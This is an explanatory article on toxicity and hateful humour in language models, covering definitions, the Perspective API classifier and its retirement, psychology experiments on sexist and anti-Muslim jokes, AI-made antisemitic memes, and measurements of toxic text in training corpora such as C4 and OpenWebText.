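# Toxicity and Hateful Humour in Language Models: Training Data, Outputs and Detection

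## What are toxic text and jokes that demean a group?

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. These models learn from enormous collections of text, much of it from the web, which includes insults, abuse and jokes that demean women, Jews, gay people, disabled people and many others. A model can reproduce all of this. Researchers call text toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or hateful, and for roughly a decade they have tried to measure toxicity, keep it out of what models write, and detect it in what people post. Jokes make this work harder because they can belittle a whole group in clean language.

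### How developers build a language model

Language models are trained in two stages. In pretraining, the first and by far the larger stage, software processes a huge body of text and gradually adjusts the model to better predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer is the token that actually comes next. The resulting model can continue almost any passage, including insults, in the style of the text it learned from.

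Post-training then turns the pretrained model into an assistant and discourages unwanted outputs. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) describes one common form, supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on instructions paired with suitable answers. Developers often add a round in which people or other models compare answers and the training favours the better one.

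Developers can act against toxicity at either stage. Before pretraining, according to Wang and colleagues, they usually remove low-quality pages first, then duplicates, then toxic documents. The last step requires a toxicity filter, which may be a word list, a set of rules or a trained program. Detoxification is any method that lowers the toxicity of a model's outputs, during or after training.

### Rude, hateful, dark and demeaning

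Most research on toxicity has borrowed its definition from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* counts a comment as toxic if it is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and would probably drive somebody out of the conversation. This definition is broad, and a comment doesn't have to target anyone to meet it.

Hate speech attacks or degrades people because of a protected trait such as race, religion, sexuality or disability. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) complain in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that studies often set out to examine hate speech but then measure toxicity without saying so. Some commercial products separate the two. Google Cloud's *Moderate text*, for example, lists "Toxic" for rude content and "Derogatory" for negative comments about identity.

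Definitions of hate also differ. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) compares the written policies behind several moderation systems. The policy from MLCommons, a consortium that sets shared standards for AI, covers text that "demeans or dehumanizes" people for their personal characteristics. OpenAI's covers content that expresses, incites or promotes hate. A polite statement that some group is inferior easily fits the MLCommons definition but only arguably fits OpenAI's.

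Offensive language is the most loosely defined of these terms. It covers anything readers find insulting, vulgar or upsetting, including swearing, so what counts as offensive depends heavily on the reader.

A stereotype is a widely shared belief that the members of a group have some trait in common, such as meanness with money or bad driving. Disparagement humour, known in everyday language as demeaning jokes, belittles a person or a social group, often through a stereotype. Psychologists study how such jokes affect the people who hear them. Dark humour deals with a taboo or painful subject, such as death or illness, and may or may not demean anyone.

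Four mild examples show that a text can fit one of these terms without fitting another. Jigsaw's demonstration rated the climate comment as highly toxic, as reproduced in Nieman Lab's *This tool from Google parent Alphabet tries to tackle toxic comments* (2017). The other three examples are invented.

| Text | Rude words | Demeans a group | Term that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| On climate change: "If you think differently you're an idiot." | Yes | No | Toxic, but not hate speech |
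| "Women are a delight to have in the office, though one wouldn't give them the budget." | No | Yes | Demeaning statement; hate speech on a broad definition |
| "The undertaker offered me a loyalty card. I said I'd only need the one stamp." | No | No | Dark humour |
| "Our driving school has an offer for women: the second garage door is free." | No | Yes | Disparagement humour |

A list of forbidden words would catch the climate comment but miss the other three texts, including both that demean women. The remark about the budget is an explicit harm because it states its claim about women directly, though in polite words. The driving-school joke is an implicit harm. It never states that women drive badly, but the audience has to supply that belief for the garage door to make sense.

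### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into categories. Developers train it on examples that people have labelled, and it learns which features of the wording go with each label. Toxicity classifiers usually return a score from 0 to 1, and whoever uses the classifier picks a threshold above which text counts as toxic. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), working at Jigsaw, warned in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* that the choice of threshold can change a result drastically.

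At a given threshold, a classifier's recall is the share of harmful items it catches, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags.

Suppose that 80 of 1,000 comments are toxic. This proportion is realistic, since raters labelled 8% of the 1.8 million forum comments that Borkan and colleagues released as toxic. Suppose also that at a threshold of 0.5 a classifier flags 60 of the toxic comments and 46 of the 920 harmless ones. Its recall is 60/80, or 75%, and its false positive rate is 46/920, or 5%. Even at that rate, more than four in ten of the 106 flagged comments are harmless, because harmless comments are so much more common than toxic ones. With the threshold raised to 0.9, the classifier might flag only 40 toxic comments and 9 harmless ones, which cuts the false positive rate to about 1% but also cuts recall to 50%. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of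 error but increases the other, and only a better classifier reduces both.

An average false positive rate can also hide large differences between kinds of text. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, asked Claude Haiku 5.5, a small current model from Anthropic, the same question that human raters had answered about 1.25 million news comments. Among the comments that most raters had not called toxic, the model flagged 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those that used it four or more times. A single human rater, judged against the others, flagged 6% and 10%. The model flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article" but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

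When a model wrongly flags text by or about minorities as toxic, the words responsible are often the names of their groups. A Jigsaw slide on the biases of naively trained models shows the sentence "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" with a toxicity score of 0.82. A filter with a threshold below that score would remove the festival notice as abuse.

### Perspective API

Most of the toxicity scores in the research literature come from one classifier, Perspective API, which Jigsaw launched in 2017. An API is an interface between programs. A website or a researcher's script sends Perspective a piece of text and gets a score back. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) traces the project to a meeting between Jigsaw's Conversation AI group and women whom the Gamergate harassment campaign had targeted. Conversation AI concluded that abuse drives people out of conversations,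 which explains why the second half of its definition of toxicity is about people leaving a discussion. Wikipedia and *The New York Times* were partners, and the newspaper shared 16 million moderated comments. Besides toxicity, the service scores insults, threats, profanity and "identity attack", the attribute nearest to hate speech.

The scores are based on the judgments of paid crowd workers. Borkan and colleagues describe a scheme in which raters read a comment and chose between "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" and "Not Toxic". According to a copy of Jigsaw's documentation kept by ModsysML, a moderation software project, three to ten raters judged each comment, and its label was the share who found it toxic. A comment that six out of ten raters found toxic was labelled 0.6. Jigsaw then trained a model to predict that label for text it had not seen. *A New Generation of Perspective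 API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a version trained on 38 million labelled records in 18 languages, heavily skewed towards English.

Under the public definition, a toxic comment must be both rude and likely to make people leave. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the raters' guidelines required only one of these. They also doubt that toxic comments make people leave, citing an experiment in which people spent less time on social media once toxic posts no longer appeared in their feeds.

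According to Jigsaw, a score of 0.7 means that seven in ten readers would find the text toxic. Its documentation, as quoted on the code-sharing site GitHub, gives the example of "You are an idiot", where a score of 0.8 means that eight in ten people would. On this reading, the score is the likelihood that a reader will find a comment toxic and doesn't measure severity, so a comment scored 0.9 need not be nastier than one scored 0.7.

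Researchers also disagree about whether the score can be read as a probability. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) read it that way in *RealToxicityPrompts*, a widely used test of how readily models produce toxic text, because Jigsaw had calibrated the scores by adjusting them to match observed frequencies. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw did this on a collection in which half the comments were toxic, unlike any real forum. If a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of toxicity in that collection, then by Bayes' rule it means only about a 17% chance where 8% of comments are toxic, assuming that toxic and harmless comments otherwise look the same in both places. It seems safest to use the scores to rank texts rather than as percentages.

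Researchers have used different thresholds for toxicity. Gehman and colleagues counted a text as toxic if it scored above 0.5. The documentation that ModsysML copied recommends 0.7 or 0.9 for studies of harassment, and 0.9 or 0.95 for filtering training data, because lower thresholds increase the potential for bias. The shares of "toxic" text reported in two studies may therefore not be comparable.

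The tool also measured mostly rudeness, in line with its definition. When MIT Technology Review tested the early version, "Trump sucks" scored 96% and "The Holocaust never happened" scored 21%. Jigsaw has since replaced that model, but Hartmann and colleagues still list hatred that relies on background knowledge among the things Perspective systematically misses. The driving-school joke is a mild example of the same problem.

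Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Of these, 83 tested it as a detector, 50 used it to measure online discussion, 29 used it to filter the training data of language models, 61 used it to evaluate the models, and 18 were critiques. Many researchers depended on Perspective because it was free, replied in about a tenth of a second and carried Google's name. It also beat academic hate speech detectors on realistic data, though it did poorly in absolute terms. Once the main benchmarks had adopted it, anyone who wanted comparable results had to use it too.

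Some checks of Perspective were partly encouraging. For *RealToxicityPrompts*, three of the researchers judged 100 web documents by hand and agreed with Perspective on 88% of them. But the study needed to score machine-written text, and on 100 texts written by GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, agreement fell to 80%. The correlation between the researchers' judgments and Perspective's scores also fell, from 0.83 to 0.65.

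### What the end of Perspective means for older results

Perspective's last day of service is December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw stopped accepting new usage requests after February 2026 and offers no direct help with moving to another system. It says it is closing Perspective because AI capabilities have evolved and demand for a standalone tool has fallen. Large language models are already taking over much of Perspective's work.

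Perspective's scores were unstable well before the closure, because Jigsaw retrained the model without always announcing it. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the same sentence openings from *RealToxicityPrompts* in February 2023. Perspective rated 11,676 of them toxic, 46% fewer than the 21,744 it had rated toxic in 2020. Some of the old scores had plainly been mistakes. For example, the score for "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" fell from 0.84 to 0.11.

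The rankings of models also changed when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the saved outputs of 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark from Stanford. One OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd on the list of least toxic models, although its outputs were the same. Comparing a new model's score with an older model's published score could therefore show an improvement that came only from Jigsaw's update to its scoring tool.

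Their remedy was to rescore the old outputs alongside the new ones, but nobody will be able to do that with Perspective from January. Hartmann and colleagues have saved its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, which provide a reference point only for those texts. Perspective results are now historical measurements and need to be reported with their date and threshold. To compare a model from 2027 with GPT-2, researchers will have to run the surviving outputs of both through another classifier, which will make its own errors.

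## What harm do demeaning jokes do?

A demeaning joke might hurt the people it targets, teach its audience to think worse of them, or embolden people who already dislike them. Psychologists have some evidence that such jokes discourage their targets and embolden the prejudiced, though several of the findings are shaky. They have little evidence that hearing a joke changes what anyone believes. The experiments described here all used jokes written by people, so their results apply to a language model's jokes only if audiences react the same way regardless of who or what wrote them.

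### Prejudiced norm theory

Experiments have found little evidence that demeaning jokes spread stereotypes. *Social Consequences of Disparagement Humor* (Ford and Ferguson, 2004) reviews experiments by Olson, Maio and Hobden, who showed people jokes about men or lawyers, serious insults about the same groups, or neutral jokes. Only one of 83 tests for an effect on attitudes or stereotypes was statistically significant, while chance alone would produce about four at the usual 5% level. Men and lawyers are hardly vulnerable groups, but a 2001 study by Ford and two colleagues found that sexist jokes didn't change hostile men's stereotypes of women either.

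Telling demeaning jokes may worsen the teller's attitude toward the group they target. Canadians who recited jokes about Newfoundlanders described Newfoundlanders more negatively afterwards, possibly because people infer their attitudes partly from what they hear themselves say.

Ford and Ferguson proposed that hearing a demeaning joke leaves attitudes alone but changes what seems acceptable. They called this prejudiced norm theory. Suppose that a manager tells the joke about women and garage doors at a staff lunch. According to the theory, the following happens:

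1. The staff recognise a joke and switch to a playful way of listening, in which people suspend their usual criticism.
2. Anyone who goes along with the joke tacitly agrees that, at this table, nobody has to take the belittling of women seriously. Anyone who objects breaks the agreement.
3. Those who went along treat this temporary norm as a guide to their own conduct, and become more tolerant of discrimination against women.
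4. All of this happens mostly in people who were already prejudiced, because they are readier to accept the joke and readier to use the freedom it gives them.

The theory makes two fairly specific, testable predictions. A serious remark with the same message shouldn't have the effect, because it puts listeners on their guard. The joke's effect should also depend on how prejudiced the listener already was.

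### Experiments on sexist jokes

In a 2000 study, Ford gave men and women either sexist jokes, neutral jokes, or serious statements of what the sexist jokes implied. One sexist joke ended with a man telling a woman to fold his clothes, and the matching statement was that a woman's place is in the home. People in a pretest had rated the sexist jokes and the statements as equally sexist. Participants then read about a male supervisor who patronised a new female employee and addressed her by a pet name.

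Consistent with the theory, only participants high in hostile sexism (antagonism towards women) were more tolerant of the supervisor after the sexist jokes than after the statements or the neutral jokes. Ford, Woodzicka and colleagues (2013) recount in *Sexist Humor and Beliefs that Justify Societal Sexism* that the effect weakened when Ford told participants to read the jokes as they would a serious message, which is good evidence that the playful way of listening matters.

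Later experiments measured how people would allocate money. Fitzgerald (2006), in *Sexist Humor and Willingness to Discrimination against Women*, a master's thesis that Ford supervised, asked participants to donate to a women's or a men's organisation. More hostile participants gave less to the women's organisation, and this link was stronger after sexist jokes than after sexist statements or neutral jokes. Hostility was not significantly related to donations to the men's organisation.

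In a 2008 study, participants divided funding cuts among several organisations. Ford told Live Science that men higher in sexism cut the women's organisation's funding more heavily after sexist jokes, and that participants expected others to approve of the cuts. That expectation is the temporary norm the theory describes.

In a 2013 experiment, Ford and colleagues tested whether sexist jokes also affect what men are willing to say about society. They recruited 80 men online and measured their hostile sexism. The men then imagined listening to newspaper staff exchange sexist jokes, sexist statements or neutral jokes, and rated their agreement with claims such as "relations between men and women are fair". After the sexist jokes, hostile sexism strongly predicted agreement, with each additional standard deviation of hostile sexism associated with 0.66 standard deviations more agreement. The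 corresponding slopes were close to zero after the sexist statements (-0.01) and the neutral jokes (0.08).

However, the analysis doesn't show which men's responses changed to make the slope steeper. Hostile men may have spoken more freely after the jokes, as the theory predicts, but less sexist men may also have reacted against them. The slopes are imprecise, too, because there were fewer than 30 men in each condition.

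### Which groups are vulnerable

Ford's group has argued that jokes release prejudice only when society has mixed views of the people being joked about, so that those who dislike them usually keep quiet. On this account, jokes about terrorists would not have this effect, because people already feel free to despise terrorists. Ford's group tested the idea in three experiments published in 2014.

In one study, 101 non-Muslim Americans read anti-Muslim jokes, serious anti-Muslim statements or neutral jokes. They then imagined that they had kept a new Muslim employee away from customers because she wore a burqa. Among those who had read the anti-Muslim jokes, more prejudiced participants expected to feel much less ashamed of themselves than less prejudiced participants did. In the other two groups, prejudice made no significant difference to how ashamed people expected to feel.

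In another experiment, 162 white heterosexual students recommended budget cuts for student organisations, believing that their university would consider the advice. After reading jokes about gay men, students with more anti-gay prejudice recommended larger cuts for the gay and lesbian association. This didn't happen after neutral jokes or jokes about racists. Jokes about racists also had no such effect on recommended cuts to an association for the advancement of white people.

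In the remaining experiment, 205 people played a prison warden who decided what prisoners could have, such as books, visits and fresh food. Jokes about terrorists made no difference to how prejudiced participants treated terrorists, but they did make people with anti-Muslim prejudice harsher towards Muslim prisoners. A joke can apparently harm a group it doesn't mention if its audience associates that group with the target.

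McLatchie and Thomae (2023), in *Sexist jokes don't appear to increase rape proclivity among men*, cite a 2019 study that found the same contrast, with jokes making gay men, but not politicians, more vulnerable to prejudice. But the evidence for the mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the outcome. In the burqa experiment, participants also estimated how others would judge the manager. The theory predicts that anti-Muslim jokes would strengthen the link between prejudice and expecting others to be tolerant, but the difference between conditions was not significant. In the budget experiment, the key result was right at the conventional threshold for significance.

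### Failed replications and small effects

Thomae and Viki claimed in 2013 that sexist jokes make some men more willing to commit rape. In their study of 107 men, those high in hostile sexism were more likely to say they would have acted like the attacker in a series of date-rape stories after they had read mostly sexist jokes.

McLatchie and Thomae, one of whom had led the original study, repeated it twice, with 268 and 262 men. They preregistered both attempts, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis before recruiting anyone. Neither reproduced the finding, and the first found a significant relationship in the opposite direction. They calculated a Bayes factor of 0.04 for the three studies together, which means the data were about 25 times more probable if hostile men react no differently to the jokes than if the original hypothesis is right.

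The replications had flaws. McLatchie and Thomae didn't check that participants were paying attention, although excluding those who gave incoherent answers barely changed the results. Participants also rated the neutral jokes as fairly sexist, which reduced the contrast between the two conditions. And because rape is an extreme outcome, jokes might still release milder prejudice, as McLatchie and Thomae acknowledge. But the original study borrowed its jokes from Ford's experiments, and its sample was about as large as several of theirs. Its failure to replicate is a good reason to repeat those experiments in large preregistered studies too.

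A newer test gave mixed results. In *Scrutinizing sexism in comedy under the lens of social identity threat*, Weber, Klingelhoefer and colleagues (2025) showed 384 people about a minute of stand-up by Anthony Jeselnik. Half saw jokes about women, including a rape joke, and half saw jokes about babies on planes that people had rated equally offensive. The jokes about women did not increase benevolent sexism, the patronising belief that women need men's protection. Weber and colleagues didn't measure hostile sexism, on which most of Ford's results depend, and they don't regard their study as strong evidence for or against the theory.

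Weber and colleagues did find a possible effect on women. After watching the sexist clip, women were less interested than men in taking a leading role in a made-up task. There was no such gap after the other clip. The difference between women who saw the sexist clip and women who saw the other, which is a more direct comparison, narrowly missed statistical significance. Earlier experiments they cite found that sexist jokes can make women feel disgusted or angry, and that sexist comedy can worsen women's performance on mental tasks.

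*It's just a joke, right?*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, describes the effects in these studies as small but meaningful. The effects could add up for people who hear such jokes for years, or they could fade within an hour. Almost all the experiments measured reactions within minutes, so they can't show which is true.

### Joking about one's own group, and satire

People also use jokes about stereotypes to cope with prejudice and to mock it. In *Cracking wise to break the ice*, Borgella, Howard and Maddox (2019) argue that conversations between people of different races often go badly because white people worry about seeming prejudiced and members of minorities worry about meeting prejudice. They suggest that jokes about race might relieve this tension and let people discuss subjects they would otherwise avoid. Earlier research also links humour to less emotional pain after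 stress and to higher self-esteem.

Many minority comedians joke about their own groups. The Canadian comedian Russell Peters says the person he describes may look like the victim until the audience realises they are "the winner of this joke". Borgella and colleagues are proposing a hypothesis, though, and the general benefits of laughter don't show that jokes about race reduce prejudice. Peters's method also works only if the audience notices who has won.

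Satirists who attack prejudice run the same risk. For the classic study *Archie Bunker's Bigotry* (1974), Neil Vidmar and Milton Rokeach surveyed American teenagers and Canadian adults about *All in the Family*, a television comedy that ridiculed its bigoted main character. Viewers of all kinds found it funny, but more prejudiced viewers were more likely to admire Archie and side with him against his liberal son-in-law.

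Heather LaMarre and two colleagues found something similar in *The Irony of Satire* (2009), a study of the comedian Stephen Colbert, who was then playing a pompous conservative pundit. Conservatives and liberals found him equally funny, but conservatives were more likely to think he was only pretending to joke and meant what he said.

Both studies show that audiences can take a joke in a way its well-meaning writer didn't intend. Neither shows that satire made anyone more prejudiced, since viewers already held their attitudes before watching. But if prejudiced viewers take satire as agreement, prejudiced norm theory suggests that it could license their prejudice just as an ordinary demeaning joke could.

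### Joking as cover

Jokers can also benefit from uncertainty about what they mean. Ford and Ferguson note that people who are unexpectedly criticised for a demeaning joke often say it was "only a joke". They can then disown the message to their critics while still taking credit for it with people who like it.

Some extremists have adopted this as a policy. In 2017 HuffPost published a leaked style guide for contributors to the Daily Stormer, an American neo-Nazi website. It instructed them to write so that outsiders couldn't tell whether they were joking. The guide's author added that the humour was a ploy and that he really did want to kill Jews. The guide doesn't show how many readers the tactic won over.

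Ordinary commenters also use indirect wording. In the first issue of the journal Digital Hate Review (2026), Wu, Kikkisetti and colleagues describe a study of 304 comments on the news sites Zeit Online and The Guardian that equated Israel's actions with Nazism. Only one made the comparison explicitly. The rest relied on irony, analogies, coded language and visual cues. These commenters may not have been extremists or planned to deceive anyone, but their comments would be similarly easy to disown.

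### AI-made memes and videos

Image and video generators have made it much easier to produce hateful memes and clips. CyberWell, a non-profit that monitors antisemitism online and presses platforms to act on it, examined 307 AI-made posts from January 2025 to February 2026 in *AI-Generated Antisemitism* (2026). The posts drew over 30 million views. A third of the posts showed Jews as greedy or obsessed with money, and about a fifth contained hate speech related to the Holocaust.

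Platforms eventually removed 63.5% of the posts. The rate was 88% on TikTok, 67% on Meta's platforms, 28% on YouTube and 20% on X. The posts that stayed up were typically implicit, using humour, mockery, stereotyped images or labels such as "#satire".

CyberWell's staff chose and vetted these posts themselves, so the percentages describe their collection rather than social media as a whole. In that collection, 98.4% of the posts dated from June 2025 or later. A real surge would produce that pattern, but so would a search that favoured recent posts. According to Ynet's *AI videos and memes turn antisemitism into viral content for kids*, the removal rates record what happened after the platforms received reports, so they probably make the platforms' moderation look better than it is. Many posts collected hundreds of thousands of views or more before they disappeared.

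Much of the other recent work is about what Instagram recommends. *Instagram's Algorithm Is Promoting Antisemitic Content, Report Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes tests by the Nexus Project, a group that studies antisemitism. The group opened new Instagram accounts and searched for terms related to Jews. On one account, the first result for "synagogue" was an AI-made video of a rabbi welcoming the Antichrist, with over a million views. After the testers watched antisemitic videos for less than an hour, almost everything on the account's home page was antisemitic. Harrison Dupré tried similar searches on a decoy account and got similar results.

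The Nexus testers had sought out such videos, and a recommendation system is supposed to supply more of what people watch. The Combat Antisemitism Movement, a campaigning organisation, instead tested accounts that engaged only with mainstream self-improvement posts. Instagram showed these accounts antisemitic conspiracy theories within days too, according to JNS's *Instagram algorithm steers users toward antisemitic content within days, watchdog says*. The movement also drew attention to "Rabbi Goldman", an AI-made character who spreads conspiracy theories to more than 1.4 million followers, according to Jewish Insider's *New report highlights fake AI rabbis spreading antisemitism on Instagram* (2026).

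These groups counted posts, views and recommendations, but they didn't measure whether viewers became more prejudiced or treated anyone differently. A view may also come from somebody who was appalled. The experiments on sexist jokes did measure effects on people, but they used a handful of jokes in artificial settings. None of the research covered here tested how a steady supply of AI-made hateful memes affects the people who watch them.

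Several campaigners blame a policy change at Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook. In January 2025 the company ended its partnership with outside fact-checkers in the United States, lifted some restrictions on speech and began to rely more on users to report harmful posts. Meta argued that its moderation had gone "too far" and was censoring harmless content.

Views of Nazi-themed and racist merchandise on Instagram rose nearly fourfold after the change, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found, according to JNS's *Instagram algorithm promoted accounts selling extremist merchandise*. The change may have caused the rise, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, tested enforcement more directly by reporting 150 accounts and 103 posts with links to white supremacists, terrorist organisations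 or sellers of Nazi goods. Instagram removed 11 of the accounts and 8 of the posts, Jewish Insider (2026) reported. The test covered extremist content in general, not AI-made posts or jokes specifically.

Meta rejects the criticism. It told Harrison Dupré that it had not removed any protections specific to antisemitism, and that violations of its rules on hateful conduct had been about as common since 2025 as before. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Nexus findings, because hateful posts can be a small share of everything on a platform and still be most of what someone who watches them sees. A count of violations also leaves out hateful posts that the rules now allow and those that Meta wrongly judges to be allowed.

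In November 2025 a Facebook user posted a realistic, apparently AI-made video in which a Scottish councillor seemed to welcome refugees even if they committed rape. The councillor and another person reported it, but no human moderator reviewed it. Meta later concluded that the video broke none of its rules. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, overruled the company in *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026). A majority held that the video accused refugees as a group of sexual violence and was therefore hate speech. The minority thought it targeted the councillor's supposed opinions, which would make it political speech.

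## How do language models learn toxic text from online communities?

Toxic documents make up a small share of a typical corpus, or collection of training text. But a corpus can hold hundreds of millions of documents, so even a small share gives a model plenty of examples to learn from.

### How much toxic text training data contains

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on about eight million web documents that Reddit users had linked to. Gehman and colleagues ran Perspective on these documents and found that 4.3%, or roughly 340,000, scored at least 0.5 for toxicity. OpenAI had excluded links from a list of sexually explicit and offensive forums, yet only 2.1% of documents in OpenWebText, a public replica of the corpus, scored that high.

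C4, a web corpus from Google, excludes pages that contain words from a list of insults, slurs and vulgar terms. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) reports that 0.6% of C4 is toxic, using Perspective and the same threshold. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) used a language model to judge three million web pages against a list of harms, and reports 2.11% for C4. It reports 4.1% for Common Crawl, the huge web archive from which C4 comes, but more than half of that is sexual content.

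Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, examined ten corpora with a classifier that checked each sentence, and counted a document as toxic if any sentence was flagged. By this measure, 16.5% of OpenWebText is toxic, about eight times the figure from Perspective.

They also searched for words on a list of potentially offensive terms. The list matched only 0.01% of C4's documents, presumably because Google's filter had already removed most pages with such words. The highest share, 17%, was in a corpus of academic papers. These papers are long, so each one has many chances to contain a listed word, even though they are hardly more abusive than the web.

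BabyLM is a much smaller corpus of about 100 million words, roughly as many as a child encounters by age 13. It includes speech addressed to children, children's books, subtitles and Wikipedia. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, ran two classifiers on it and found that 3.39% of its sentences were toxic or hateful. One classifier labelled 3.12% toxic and the other labelled 0.55% hate speech, with some overlap.

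| Corpus | Toxic share | What counted as toxic | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's training data | 4.3% of documents | Perspective score of at least 0.5 | Gehman and colleagues |
| OpenWebText | 2.1% of documents | Perspective score of at least 0.5 | Gehman and colleagues |
| OpenWebText | 16.5% of documents | At least one sentence flagged by a classifier | Elazar and colleagues |
| C4 | 0.6% of documents | Perspective score of at least 0.5 | Welbl and colleagues |
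| C4 | 2.11% of pages | A language model's judgment, covering sexual and illegal content too | *Towards Safer Pretraining* |
| C4 | 5.75% of documents | At least one sentence flagged by a classifier | Elazar and colleagues |
| C4 | 0.01% of documents | At least one word on a list | Elazar and colleagues |
| BabyLM | 3.39% of sentences | Sentence flagged by either of two classifiers | Trhlik and colleagues |

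Much of the disagreement comes from whether toxicity is counted by sentence or by document, and the two shares can't be compared. If a classifier flags 0.5% of sentences, scattered at random, a document of 30 sentences has a 14% chance of containing at least one flagged sentence (1 − 0.995³⁰). At BabyLM's rate of 3.39%, the chance would be about 64%. The real figures would be lower because toxic sentences tend to cluster in the same documents.

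The definitions differ as well, and each classifier makes different mistakes, so only figures from the same method are worth comparing. For example, by Perspective's scores, the share of toxic documents in GPT-2's training data was about seven times the share in C4. None of these methods was designed to find demeaning jokes in clean language, so the figures probably leave out many of them.

### Forums, joke collections and data licences

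Some of the most hostile text online comes from the "Politically Incorrect" board of the forum 4chan, known as /pol/. Users can post without an account, and moderators do very little. *Raiders of the Lost Kek* (2020) presents a dataset of 134.5 million posts made on the board over three and a half years. It also describes the board's slang, much of which isn't offensive in itself. "Kek", for example, began as a variant of "LOL", and an "anon" is an anonymous poster.

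Reddit influenced GPT-2 less directly, through the pages its users linked to. OpenWebText included a linked page only if the Reddit post containing the link had a popularity score of at least three. This filter works poorly in communities where abusive posts are popular. Gehman and colleagues traced at least 40,000 documents in GPT-2's training data to r/The_Donald, a forum that Reddit had quarantined, and at least 4,000 to r/WhiteRights, which Reddit had banned. These are minimum figures because OpenAI didn't record where each document came from, and the researchers could trace only those that also appeared in OpenWebText. Documents shared on banned or quarantined forums were considerably more toxic than the rest, as were articles from unreliable news sites.

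Joke forums are another source of toxic text. Reddit users have posted hundreds of thousands of jokes to r/Jokes, and researchers have compiled them into datasets for work on humour. These datasets put harmless puns and jokes about women or Jews under the same label. The corpus studies above didn't count jokes separately, so they can't show how common demeaning jokes are in training data.

Developers of leading models now disclose little about their training data, as Elazar and colleagues complained of OpenAI and Google. Contracts and lawsuits reveal some of it. Google agreed to pay $60 million to train its models on Reddit's content, according to *Reddit's data becomes a battleground in the AI gold rush* (Albergotti, 2025). OpenAI also has a licence, according to Fortune (2025). Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025, alleging that Anthropic's bots had taken users' comments after Reddit asked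 the company to stop. Anthropic said it disagreed and would defend itself. X changed its privacy policy in 2023 to allow AI training on public posts, which gives the makers of the chatbot Grok a large supply of online conversation. These deals and disputes show that developers value such conversation, but not which forums they include or how they filter them.

### Why a model reproduces abuse

In pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave the token that came next a probability of q, the penalty, or loss, is −ln q. The loss is small when q is close to 1 and very large when q is close to 0. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss.

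Suppose that the words "People who disagree with me are" appear many times in a corpus, and that the next word is an insult 30% of the time. A model that gives insults a total probability of 30% has an average loss of 0.61 on the choice between an insult and anything else. A politer model that gives them 1% has an average loss of 1.39. In general, if insults follow with frequency p, the average loss is

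−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q),

which is lowest when q equals p. Training therefore rewards a model for being exactly as abusive as its text, no more and no less.

The right frequency also depends on who is likely to be writing. An insult is more likely to be the next word in a /pol/ post than in an encyclopedia article. A model predicts better if it uses the prompt as evidence about the source, and Bayes' rule gives the strength of that evidence.

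Imagine that 2% of a corpus comes from a hostile forum and that a certain phrase is 50 times likelier there than elsewhere. The chance that a passage containing the phrase comes from the forum is

(0.02 × 50) / (0.02 × 50 + 0.98 × 1) = 1 / 1.98 ≈ 51%.

One phrase has raised the probability that the text was posted on the forum from 2% to about 51%. If text turns abusive 40% of the time on the forum and 1% of the time elsewhere, the chance of an abusive continuation rises from about 2% to 21%. A second phrase of the same kind, if it occurs independently of the first, would raise the probability that the text is from the forum to 98%.

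The phrase doesn't have to be offensive. A prompt with "anon" and "kek" in it contains no insult, but it resembles /pol/ far more than it resembles a newspaper. The more closely a model matches its training text, the more closely its predictions must agree with Bayes' rule, even though nobody programs it to apply the rule and it may not carry out anything like this calculation internally.

### RealToxicityPrompts

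To build RealToxicityPrompts in 2020, Gehman and colleagues took 100,000 sentences from OpenWebText, spread evenly across the range of toxicity scores, cut each in half, and used the first half as a prompt. About 22,000 of the prompts were toxic and about 77,000 were not. Each model generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for every prompt, and Perspective scored them for toxicity.

The benchmark has two main measures. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 toxicity scores for each prompt, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scored 0.5 or more.

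GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time, had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.75 and a toxicity probability of 87% after toxic prompts. After harmless prompts, the figures were 0.52 and 50%. All five models or versions tested had toxicity probabilities between 44% and 60% after harmless prompts. GPT-1 had the highest, although OpenAI had trained it on books rather than web pages. The books also contained a lot of toxic text, so forums are not the only source of toxic training data.

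Toxicity probability is the chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt is toxic, so a value of 50% doesn't mean that half of GPT-3's continuations were toxic. If each continuation has a 5% chance of being toxic, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 is 1 − 0.95²⁵, or 72%. A toxicity probability of 50% implies that at least 2.7% of continuations were toxic on average. The average could be well above that if a few prompts produced much of the toxic text.

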